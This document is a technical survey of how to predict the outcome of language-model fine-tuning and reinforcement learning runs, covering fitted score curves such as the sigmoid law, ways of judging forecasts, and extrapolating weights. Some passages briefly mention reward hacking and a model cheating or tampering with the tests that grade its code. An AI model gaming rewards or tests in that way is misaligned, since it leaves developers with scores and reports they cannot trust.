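# Predicting the result of a fine-tuning or reinforcement learning run without performing it

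## What is forecast, from what, and how a forecast is judged

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. Post-training is all the training that follows, which turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions, writes code or works on mathematics problems. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers; training on human preferences between answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. A post-training run can last hours or weeks, and developers usually learn the result by finishing it. Researchers have begun to ask how much of the result they can predict from information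 that takes less time or computation to obtain than the run itself.

### What post-training does to a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It therefore defines a probability distribution over complete outputs for any prompt, which in reinforcement learning (RL) is called the policy. Training changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the logits. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it like a finished model.

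SFT adjusts the weights so that, given a prompt, each token of a written answer becomes more probable. In RL, the model writes its own outputs instead, and training makes the better ones more likely.

One RL step in the experiments of Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, runs as follows. The system draws 48 mathematics problems, and the current model writes 16 attempts at each, 768 in all. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns a reward of +1 or −1. An attempt together with its reward is a rollout. The algorithm, a relative of the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

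advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update changes the weights to make the tokens of correct attempts more probable and those of wrong attempts less probable. There is a limit on how much one update can gain by shifting any single token's probability. The slightly changed model then attempts the next 48 problems.

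If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns from a hard problem only when it solves it at least once. A model that solves a problem in 4% of its attempts has about a 48% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁶) of solving it at least once in 16. The corresponding measure for a whole test set is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

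*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of RL can depend heavily on how often the model already produces the rewarded behavior. The researchers rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before RL and 99.9% after. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before RL, and still never did afterward. After SFT on a mixture of quotations that included the target, Qwen3-8B produced it in 43% of samples, and RL then raised this to 100%. The result also depends on what the reward measures. On a single competition problem, a model that began at 4% reached only 10% when the reward depended on the final answer alone, but 92% when the researchers also gave credit for correct intermediate steps.

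Many RL methods also penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. It is calculated by sampling outputs from the trained model, dividing the probability the trained model gives each output by the probability the starting model gave it, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Identical models have a KL divergence of zero. If the starting model split its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. Khatri and colleagues leave this penalty out, as several large training projects now do.

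### Why a forecast is worth having

Forecasting a small run may be of little use, because performing it can be quick and inexpensive. In *PocketRL*, Chung and Du (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in under eight hours on one consumer graphics card, for $4.71.

Large runs can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Ai2 resumed RL on its 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), its announcement of a family of open models. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Chung and Du's cost table implies a price of roughly $3 per hour for an H100, a common data-center GPU, so the extension alone would cost about $340,000. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours on their longest run and more than 400,000 on the whole study. DeepSeek reported that training its R1 reasoning model cost $294,000,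 on top of some $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

RL takes a lot of GPU time, partly because the model has to generate so much text to learn from. In one of Khatri and colleagues' standard runs, 64 of the 80 GPUs only generated attempts. Generation also leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a GPU's peak capacity, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining and SFT. Post-training can also use a lot of compute relative to pretraining. The RL run behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, by Khatri and colleagues' account, but Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports a coding model whose post-training used more compute than its base model's pretraining.

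One of the two main uses of a forecast is to choose between training recipes, meaning combinations of algorithm, data and settings. Khatri and colleagues found that the recipe that leads early can finish behind, so trying each one briefly and keeping the leader can select the wrong recipe. For example, small batches of problems gave better results than large ones at first but leveled off lower. The developer therefore needs an estimate of each recipe's final performance.

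The other use of a forecast is to anticipate a harmful behavior before training instills it. The standard worry is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. The research group EleutherAI points out that producing evidence of such behavior takes a lot of compute. By the time the behavior is common enough to see in ordinary samples, the developer has already run the training that instilled it. An earlier warning would leave time to fix the reward or stop the run.

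### What a forecast can be about, and what it can draw on

The simplest thing to forecast is a score, such as the share of held-out problems the model will solve after 10,000 steps. A more ambitious goal is to predict the whole model that training would produce, either as a set of weights or as a distribution over outputs, which one could then put through any test. One can also forecast how often the model will show a particular behavior, such as refusing a request or tampering with the tests that grade its code.

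Forecasting one of these objects well does not mean forecasting the others well. Ai2's 21-day extension added more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Even a perfect forecast of the AIME gain would have been little help in predicting the IFBench gain. An average score on a single test also doesn't show which problems the model has learned to solve, and the model may reach the forecast score by cheating. A forecast of the whole model could in principle be used to answer all these questions, but it would have to be accurate enough in every respect that someone later asks about, and models with similar weights may still behave differently.

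Forecasts draw on four sources of information. One is the early part of the run, if it has begun. The forecaster looks at how the score, weights or outputs have changed so far and assumes they will keep changing in some regular way. That assumption fails if training becomes unstable or learning changes suddenly.

Checkpoints from somebody else's run can help forecast which problems a new run will improve on. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, collected eighteen post-trained versions of two small base models and measured how much each had improved on individual competition mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved. The gains of a single checkpoint correlated with those of an unrelated run on the same base model at 0.52 for one base and 0.34 for the other. A combination of signals available before training, including the base model's success rate and the probability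 it gave to correct solutions, correlated with the gains at 0.33 and 0.17. The checkpoint has to come from the same base model, though, because average gains on the two bases correlated at only 0.25.

Smaller runs are a third source. The forecaster trains small models, fits a formula that relates their results to size and compute, and uses it to predict the result for a larger model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses such a formula to score recipes that nobody has run and to estimate how best to divide a compute budget. The estimated best share for RL rises from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% for one of 680 million. These models are tiny by current standards, and whether the formula holds at a thousand times the size has to be tested separately.

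Finally, a forecaster can sample outputs from the starting model, or from an early checkpoint, and compute their rewards. Since RL makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, the samples indicate which behaviors it will reinforce. Sampling takes little compute, but it shows only what the model already does. With ten thousand samples from Qwen3-8B, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that RL could not teach it the film quotation. The same samples would have been a poor guide to a run with a more informative reward, or to a behavior that the model first produces halfway through training.

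### How to judge a forecast

A prediction counts as a forecast only if the forecaster fixed it before seeing the result. In most published tests, the researchers already have the finished run, and they hide the later part and predict it from the earlier part. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, fit a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and compare it with the next 8,000. This is reasonable as long as the later data doesn't influence the forecast. A researcher who tries several formulas and keeps the one that matched the finished run has used the result, even if each formula was fitted only to the earlier data. When Duan compares a checkpoint with the best signal from the base model, he picks that signal using the other runs, so the run being tested doesn't influence the choice.

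The length of a forecast matters as much as its accuracy. The observation window is the part of the run that the forecaster may use, and the forecast horizon is the distance from the end of that window to the predicted point. A forecast from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours spans a doubling of compute. Forecasting only the last tenth of a run is much easier, especially if the score has already leveled off, so a one-point error should be judged differently in the two cases.

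Accuracy also needs a comparison, and the natural one is the guess that nothing changes after the last observation. Take an invented run that scores 80% at the end of the observation window and finishes at 85%. A forecast of 84% misses by one point, which sounds excellent. But "no change" misses by only five. The fair measure is the share of the remaining gain that the forecast captured:

1 − |forecast − result| / |last observation − result| = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8

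So the forecast captured four fifths of what was left to predict. A forecast of 80% would have scored zero, and one of 78% would have scored −0.4, which is worse than not forecasting. The measure becomes erratic when the model's score barely changes, because it then divides by a number close to zero. In that case, it is sensible to conclude that there was little to forecast.

A prediction of no improvement can be hard to beat. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes RL on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already gone through extensive RL for coding. Scores on the four benchmarks in the announcement's main comparison rose by 4.5 to 5.8 points, so a prediction of no improvement would have been within six points on all four. Final accuracy is also easier to predict than gains, because much of it is already there before training. In Duan's results, signals available before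 training accounted for 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy on the two base models, but only 30% and 24% of the variation in gains.

Two runs of the same recipe make different random choices and end with slightly different results, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. Khatri and colleagues ran one recipe three times and settled on a margin of two percentage points for the final pass rate that their curves predict. Chung and Du, also with three runs per method, report spreads of 0.2 to 0.7 points in the average score of their 7-billion-parameter models. In the invented example, if repeated runs finish anywhere between 84% and 86%, a forecast that misses by one point is about as good as anyone could expect, and coming within 0.1 points would be luck.

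For forecasts about individual problems, Duan calculates a noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the runs' average gains that any predictor could be expected to reach. He splits the runs on one base model into two groups, averages the gains on each problem within each group, and calculates the ceiling from how well the two sets of averages agree. The ceiling is about 0.9. On one set of problems it was 0.95 and the best signal reached a correlation of 0.52, so the signal explained 0.52² / 0.95², or 30%, of the variation that could be explained. Without the ceiling, a reader could not tell whether 0.52 reflected a weak signal or an unpredictable target. A single run is much noisier than the average of several, and only 28% to 36% of the variation in its gains was common to the different runs.

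Forecasting methods also differ in how much compute they require. A forecast that needs the first half of a run can save at most the second half. If a full run takes 100,000 GPU-hours, the developer uses 50,000 on each recipe the forecast rules out. Duan's method needs only a few dozen samples per problem from the base model and from one existing checkpoint. This takes far less compute, but only because another group has already trained that checkpoint. For a base model that nobody has post-trained, no such checkpoint exists.

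## Fitting the score curve of a run that has begun

The most direct way to forecast a run is to carry out part of it. The developer measures the model's score at regular intervals, fits a curve to the measurements and extends the curve to the planned end of training. This takes more compute than Duan's method but doesn't depend on anyone else's checkpoint. However, many curves can fit the early part of a run equally well and then diverge.

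### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues use the following formula for the share of problems a model solves after C GPU-hours of RL:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the score before RL begins. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach if training went on forever. Cmid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B determines how quickly the score climbs. Going from 10% of the eventual gain to 90% takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, and nine times as much if B is 2.

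The formula gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when C is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width. The score rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off.

The ceiling depends on the whole recipe, not just the model. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues changed only the numerical precision used to calculate the logits, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecast therefore applies only while the developer keeps the recipe and the training data the same.

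Rearranging the formula shows where the difficulty in fitting it lies:

(R − R0) / (A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. Its logarithm rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with slope B. A forecaster who knew the ceiling would only need to fit a straight line. But the ceiling is what the forecaster wants to find out, and the run approaches it only late in training.

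Khatri and colleagues deal with this by trying many ceilings. Every 100 training steps, they test the model on 1,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. To fit the curve to these scores, they combine each of 71 possible ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80 with each of 100 possible values of Cmid. They find the best B for each combination and keep the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors.

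The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. During this period the score rises fast and almost in a straight line, and less stable recipes can stall for a while. Including these early points may make the curve fit the later ones less well. For a stable recipe, the cutoff makes little difference. On the longest run, fits to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645 whether they started at zero, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours.

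The choice of formula matters much more. Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, where D is another constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. The run leveled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, still too high. The two formulas are nearly identical at high compute, so the disagreement comes from the earlier part of the curve, where the power law has no S-shaped bend. This comparison relies on the finished run, so it supports using the sigmoid for future runs but does not test the sigmoid's predictions.

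### The log-linear law

Other researchers use a simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = Rref + b × ln(C/Cref)

Here Rref is the score at some reference amount of compute, Cref, and b is the slope. This log-linear law approximates the middle of the sigmoid. If q is the share of the eventual gain that the model has made so far, the slope of the sigmoid against ln C is (A − R0) × B × q × (1 − q). The product q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5 and changes slowly around that point, so the sigmoid is almost straight there.

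For example, take a run with R0 = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours. The straight line that touches the curve at its midpoint rises by 5.4 percentage points per doubling of compute. It stays within 1.5 points of the sigmoid between 1,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the sigmoid is at 0.60, while the line has reached 0.70, which is above the ceiling of 0.61.

The log-linear law is useful when a run is too short to show where the score will level off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses it for this reason. The study trained small models with RL to solve chess puzzles, and most of the runs ended while the score was still rising, so a fitted ceiling would have been unreliable.

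Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also describes log-linear growth, in a large commercial model. Pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps, and accuracy on held-out tasks rose smoothly too. Meta calls the gains predictable, but it gives no fitted coefficients and no forecast made before training finished. The report is therefore evidence about the shape of the curve, but doesn't show how accurately anyone could have extended it.

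A third formula comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They work with the share of problems the model fails, L, and fit a straight line to its logarithm:

log L = −k × log C + E

Here k and E are constants for a given model. Each doubling of compute removes the same percentage of the remaining failures, about 8% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model according to the fitted values. The formula never gives a score above 100%, but it has no lower ceiling, so it will overestimate the later scores of any run that levels off early.

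### ScaleRL's forecasts

Khatri and colleagues ran the test of the sigmoid that has used the most compute so far. They tested ScaleRL, a recipe they assembled from the best options in their study. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued to 100,000. The later scores fell close to the extended curve. They repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network for each token. They fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and checked the forecast at 45,000, and the scores again stayed close to the curve.

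These forecasts span many GPU-hours but may cover only a small change in score. According to the fitted values for the 8-billion-parameter model (Cmid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), it had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The whole gain cannot exceed the ceiling of 0.645, so the second half of the run added at most about 3 points, and a forecast of no change would have been off by no more than that. The same calculation for Scout gives 90% at 16,000 hours and 98% at 45,000, a difference of at most 6 points. The results show that training can remain stable and keep following the fitted curve for a very long time. They are much weaker evidence that the method can forecast from the steep part of the curve, where a correct forecast would be more useful.

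The fits were more useful for comparing recipes. One version of ScaleRL limited the model to about 14,000 tokens per attempt, while another allowed about 32,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.610 for the short version and 0.645 for the long one, but the long version improved much more slowly, with a midpoint of 11,272 GPU-hours compared with 2,542. According to the fitted curves, the short version had made 90% of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, and the long version only 34%. A developer who compared the two scores at that point would have kept the short version. Khatri and colleagues extended the long run, and it overtook the short one, as the fit had indicated.

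The difference between 0.610 and 0.645 is well above the 0.02 margin that Khatri and colleagues derived from repeated runs. They apply this margin less strictly to runs with 8, 16, 24 and 32 attempts per problem, which they treat as essentially equivalent even though the ceilings range from 0.585 to 0.610.

All of this applies to recipes that train stably. Several popular recipes in the same study became unstable, and their scores departed from the curve.

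### How uncertain a ceiling can be

The margin of 0.02 describes how much the ceiling varies between repeats of the same run fitted in the same way. It doesn't cover the error that arises if the observation window ended too early to show the ceiling. An invented example shows how large that error can be.

Suppose a model scores 0.30 before RL, 0.455 after 4,000 GPU-hours and 0.507 after 8,000. One forecaster assumes a ceiling of 0.61. The gain so far divided by the gain still to come then rises from 1 to 2 as compute doubles, so B is 1 and Cmid is 4,000 GPU-hours. Another forecaster assumes a ceiling of 0.70. The ratio then rises from 0.63 to 1.07, a factor of 1.69, so B is 0.757 (2^0.757 = 1.69) and Cmid is about 7,300 GPU-hours. Both curves pass through both measurements. A third forecaster uses the log-linear law to draw a straight line through the same two points.

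| GPU-hours | Sigmoid, ceiling 0.61 | Sigmoid, ceiling 0.70 | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 8,000 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 16,000 | 0.548 | 0.557 | 0.558 |
| 100,000 | 0.598 | 0.651 | 0.695 |

At 16,000 GPU-hours, the two sigmoids differ by about 0.01, so a developer who doubled the run to check the forecast would probably conclude that either one had predicted the score well. At 100,000 hours they differ by about 0.05, and the log-linear forecast is another 0.04 higher. A successful forecast over one doubling is therefore poor evidence that the fitted ceiling is correct.

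Taking more measurements within the same window is of limited help. Between 1,500 and 8,000 GPU-hours, the two sigmoids differ by at most about 0.008, and a test with 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each has a random sampling error of up to 0.004. Dozens of such tests could in principle distinguish the curves, but only if the true curve followed the formula exactly. If the score departs from the formula by even half a point for a while, the fit may give the wrong ceiling. Continuing to train until the curve visibly bends is more reliable. A forecaster who can't train that long can at least report the range of ceilings that fit about equally well.

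Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, got steadier fits when they applied the sigmoid to a 7-billion-parameter model that writes machine-checked mathematical proofs. Their fits remained stable when they removed the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, and the ceiling varied by 1.1% when they dropped half of the points at random. Stable fits are easier to get with their measure, the share of 3,323 theorems that the model has proved at least once so far, because it can never fall, while an ordinary test score goes up and down.

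Bailey and colleagues use the fitted ceiling only to supplement long runs, since nobody can observe the true ceiling. A ceiling also does little to limit what the model itself can do. In their example, they developed a method that has the model invent easier practice problems for itself. Starting from the same model as their best ordinary RL recipe, this method passed that recipe's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds of training.

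### Testing the laws on other runs

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the sigmoid and the log-linear law on the same runs. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued to step 350. Continuing nearly doubled the compute because the model's outputs had become longer, so each step took more time.

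The mathematics run kept climbing and stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run with added coding problems flattened, and its log-linear forecasts were too high by a growing margin. The sigmoid better forecast that run's average score and its results on MATH500 and AIME (mathematics tests) and ACPBench (a planning test).

At step 200, a forecaster could not have relied on the quality of the fit to choose between the two laws. A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for. On ACPBench, in the run that later flattened, the log-linear law had a slightly higher R² than the sigmoid (0.934 against 0.926) but made the worse forecast. Cheng and colleagues also derive both laws from a theory of how RL changes the model's choice of solution strategy, and in that theory too, each law is an approximation over a limited range of compute.

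The two laws can also be hard to tell apart after the run has finished. For the mathematics run on AIME 2024, going from 4,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours adds 3.9 points under the fitted log-linear law and about 1.5 under the fitted sigmoid. The test has only 30 problems, so each problem is 3.3 points, which is more than the difference between the two predicted gains.

Forecasts were more accurate for mathematics than for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more between checkpoints. The average score across all the tests also fluctuated less than the scores on individual tests, so a good forecast of the average doesn't imply a good forecast for each test.

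The fitted ceilings in this study show that the invented example is plausible. For the mathematics run, the fitted ceilings for MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, were both 100%, the highest value allowed. Yet the model had improved only from 29.4% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench, and the midpoint of that fit was more than a million GPU-hours away. For the run with coding problems, the LiveCodeBench ceiling was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps, even though both fits used the same scores. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn against reading these numbers as long-run limits.

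Tan and colleagues report closer agreement from shorter windows. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes and predicted the rest of each run from its early steps, using their straight line in log L. In an appendix, they fit an S-shaped curve to only the first 30% of the steps of five models. The curve closely matches the remaining 70%, and they report an R² of 0.995 for all five models. This is encouraging, but a high R² is easy to obtain when a score climbs steadily, and it doesn't measure how many points the forecast missed by at the end. Scores also vary between repeated runs. The standard deviation across three repetitions was between about 0.5 and 1.5 points for the Qwen2.5 models but 4.2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so even an excellent method would often miss the Llama model's score by several points.

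In all of these studies, the researchers forecast runs they had designed themselves. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, instead collected 682 training runs logged by other people, including 150 RL runs from more than twenty laboratories and research projects. Each forecaster is given the first 20% of a run and predicts eight later points. The score, called skill, is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

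On RL reward curves, the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison had a skill of 0.13, meaning its typical error was only 13% smaller than that of a forecast of no further change. The methods included a power law, a weighted mixture of several formulas, and neural networks trained to extend learning curves. The same kinds of method did far better on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, which measure how well a model imitates its training examples. The best method there had a skill of 0.62.

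The contrast with ScaleRL probably has several causes. Khatri and colleagues fitted half of a run instead of a fifth, chose a recipe for its stability, and averaged 16,000 attempts for every point on the curve. Many of the public runs logged only the noisy reward from each training batch. A good fit therefore depends on how steadily the recipe trains and how carefully researchers measure the score, as well as on the formula.

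Zhao and colleagues also gave the early curves to large language models, together with each run's settings, description and code. The best model reached a skill of 0.43 on RL rewards. About a third of the strongest model's advantage over the curve fitters came from reading the description and code, which can contain information that the curve doesn't. In one set of runs that the researchers trained themselves, a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of the run, so no formula fitted to the early scores could predict its effect. Choosing whichever run was ahead at that point ordered 46% of the 36 pairs correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and ordered all 36 correctly.

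### Why one score says little about other tasks

Even an accurate curve predicts scores only on the test it was fitted to. Khatri and colleagues base their forecasts on 1,000 problems from the same collection as the training problems, because developers of pretraining forecasts do the same and the resulting curves are smooth. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the score on the 1,000 problems continued to rise. A developer who relied on a correct forecast of that score would have paid for training that no longer helped on the outside benchmarks.

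One solution is to fit a separate curve for every task. Khatri and colleagues did this for a run that mixed mathematics with coding, and both curves remained accurate when they extended the run. But each curve needs its own test problems and measurements, and nobody can fit a curve for a task they haven't thought to test.

A score curve for one subject is a poor predictor of scores in subjects that have no curve of their own. When Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, scores also rose on other mathematics tests, from school problems to competitions. Scores on coding and science hardly moved, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

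The direction of the change can even depend on the base model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems for 200 steps, with these results in percent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
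| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Both models improved at mathematics, but Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the opposite. Qwen's accuracy at refusing harmful requests fell by almost 8 points. Even a well-fitted mathematics curve does not show these other changes. Some of the losses came from changes in habit. In one ToolUse example, the original Qwen model made one correct tool call. After RL, it made the same call, then simulated further interaction and repeated the call, and the grader marked the answer wrong.

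An average can hide losses within a single test too. In the run that included coding problems, Qwen's pass@1 on CodeContests, a set of 377 programming problems, rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. Cheng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 answers to each problem before and after training. The trained model solved 12 problems that the original had never solved, but failed every time on 22 that the original had sometimes solved. One of these was to compute the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original model had solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After training, every program the model wrote for it was too slow.

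## Extending the path of the weights

A forecast of the weights produces a whole model, which could also be run on the planning, tool-use and refusal tests that a mathematics curve leaves out. It involves far more numbers than fitting a curve does, since a model with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion weights to predict. But several research groups have found that many weights drift steadily in one direction during RLVR, which suggests extending their paths in a straight line.

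### A line through two checkpoints

The simplest method takes two checkpoints, saved at steps t0 and t1, and assumes that every weight keeps changing at the same rate:

W(t′) = W(t0) + b × (W(t1) − W(t0)), where b = (t′ − t0) / (t1 − t0)

If a weight is 0.0200 at step 0 and 0.0203 at step 100, then b is 5 for step 500 and the predicted weight is 0.0215. The calculation involves no training and produces a model that runs like any other.

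The forerunner of this method is ExPO, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, applied to models trained on human preferences. ExPO takes the weights of an SFT model, W0, and the weights of the same model after preference training, W1, and computes W1 + a(W1 − W0), which is the formula above with b = 1 + a. The justification is that if moving from W0 to W1 improved the model, a short further step in the same direction should improve it again, unless W1 is already at the best point.

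In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20% of a preference dataset. Its win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length, was 12.9%. ExPO raised this to 21.3%, while ordinary training on the whole dataset reached 17.3%. ExPO is a good way to improve a model, but its result is a poor forecast of the full run, which it was never meant to predict. The length a does not correspond to any number of training steps. They choose it by trying several values and keeping the one that produces the answers a separate reward model scores highest.

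Two of their failures also matter for forecasting. When they used 40% of the data, even a small extension made the answers much longer without a lasting improvement, probably because training had pushed the model toward the long answers that raters tend to prefer. Extending the line continues every change that training made, including unwanted ones. In another test, extending the line from a pretrained model through its SFT version made the model worse.

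### How straight the path is

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how straight the path of the weights is in twelve RL runs, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each weight that changed, they fitted a line to its value against the step number and calculated R². The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across runs, and 70% to 82% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. In an SFT run, the median was only 0.43.

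When a number moves by random steps with no trend, a line fitted to its path has an R² of about 0.44 on average. The weights in the RL runs therefore had a real trend, while the paths of those in the SFT run were about as straight as random steps would be. However, the SFT run also used a different model, different data and a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) a thousand times higher. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, ran SFT controls on the same models as their RL runs and also found the regular pattern only in RL.

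The outputs also changed steadily. Wang and colleagues took a fixed set of solutions written by the starting model and tracked the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to every token. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable.

They attribute the straightness to noise in the reward. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so correct steps in failed attempts become less probable and mistakes in successful attempts become more probable. Over many updates, these errors largely cancel out, while the push toward patterns that successful attempts have in common accumulates. Those patterns stay much the same throughout the run.

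The researchers first ruled out some other explanations. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the median R² only slightly, from 0.845 to 0.835, so small updates were not the cause. It also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 32%. Replacing the usual optimizer, AdamW, with a simpler one that doesn't smooth the updates gave a median R² of 0.810. Starting RL from a base model that had not gone through SFT made no difference.

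Removing the noise from RL would have taken too much compute, so they added noise to SFT instead. For randomly chosen tokens, they reversed the training signal, so that training made the example answer's token less probable. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582, but eventually fell as they added more noise. The rise is good evidence that noise can straighten the path. But 0.582 is well below the lowest median in the RL runs, so noise of this kind explains only part of the difference.

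Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of GRPO. Let g be the direction in which the algorithm pushes the weights, and let v be the average direction that would make the starting model's successful outputs more probable. Then

‖g − (p/σ)v‖ ≤ (1/σ)(K + 2κ)d + (2CL/σ)d²

Here p is the share of outputs that succeed, σ is √(p(1 − p)), and d is the distance the weights have moved from the start. K measures how much the direction varies among the successful outputs, κ limits how fast each output's direction can change as the weights move, and C and L are constants. At the start, d is zero and the push points exactly along v. As d grows, the bound loosens and the push may turn away from v.

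The theorem guarantees a straight path only near the starting weights, because its proof assumes that the weights stay in a region where the directions hardly change, which researchers call lazy training. Wang and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail in very long runs, which are also the ones most worth forecasting. Even where it holds, the speed can vary, although the two-checkpoint formula assumes a constant speed. The factor p/σ equals √(p/(1 − p)), which rises from 0.5 when the model solves 20% of problems to 2 when it solves 80%, so the push along v becomes four times as strong.

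### How far the line can reach

Wang and colleagues tested the formula's forecasts on public checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They extended a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 to later steps. The predicted model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose with the target step until around step 900, then fell. The formula multiplies any error in the measured change by b, so at step 900, where b is 3, it triples the effect of any random fluctuation in the step-300 checkpoint.

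They recommend using the latest available checkpoint as t1 and choosing b by testing several values on validation problems. This is sensible for a developer who wants a better model, but the result is no longer a prediction about the target step, because the developer chose that step for its score.

Another remedy is to return to real training at intervals. The developer trains for m steps, measures how far the weights moved, extends that movement by n steps, and then trains again from the new position. With 20 real steps followed by 100 projected ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100, which gives the reported 6.1-fold speedup. Nine such cycles add up to 1,080 real and projected steps, so the projected steps were about as effective as real ones. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps on a schedule of 100 real and 100 projected steps, a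 speedup of only 1.6 times.

With the same number of real training steps, the method raised the average score on four tests by one to two points. On LiveCodeBench, the only coding test of the four, it did slightly worse than ordinary training in two of the four comparisons. These results are evidence of faster training but only indirect evidence about forecasting, because each return to real training corrects errors that would accumulate in a pure forecast. Extrapolating in a straight line is also unlikely to predict a collapse late in training, since the weights in these runs stopped moving linearly around that point.

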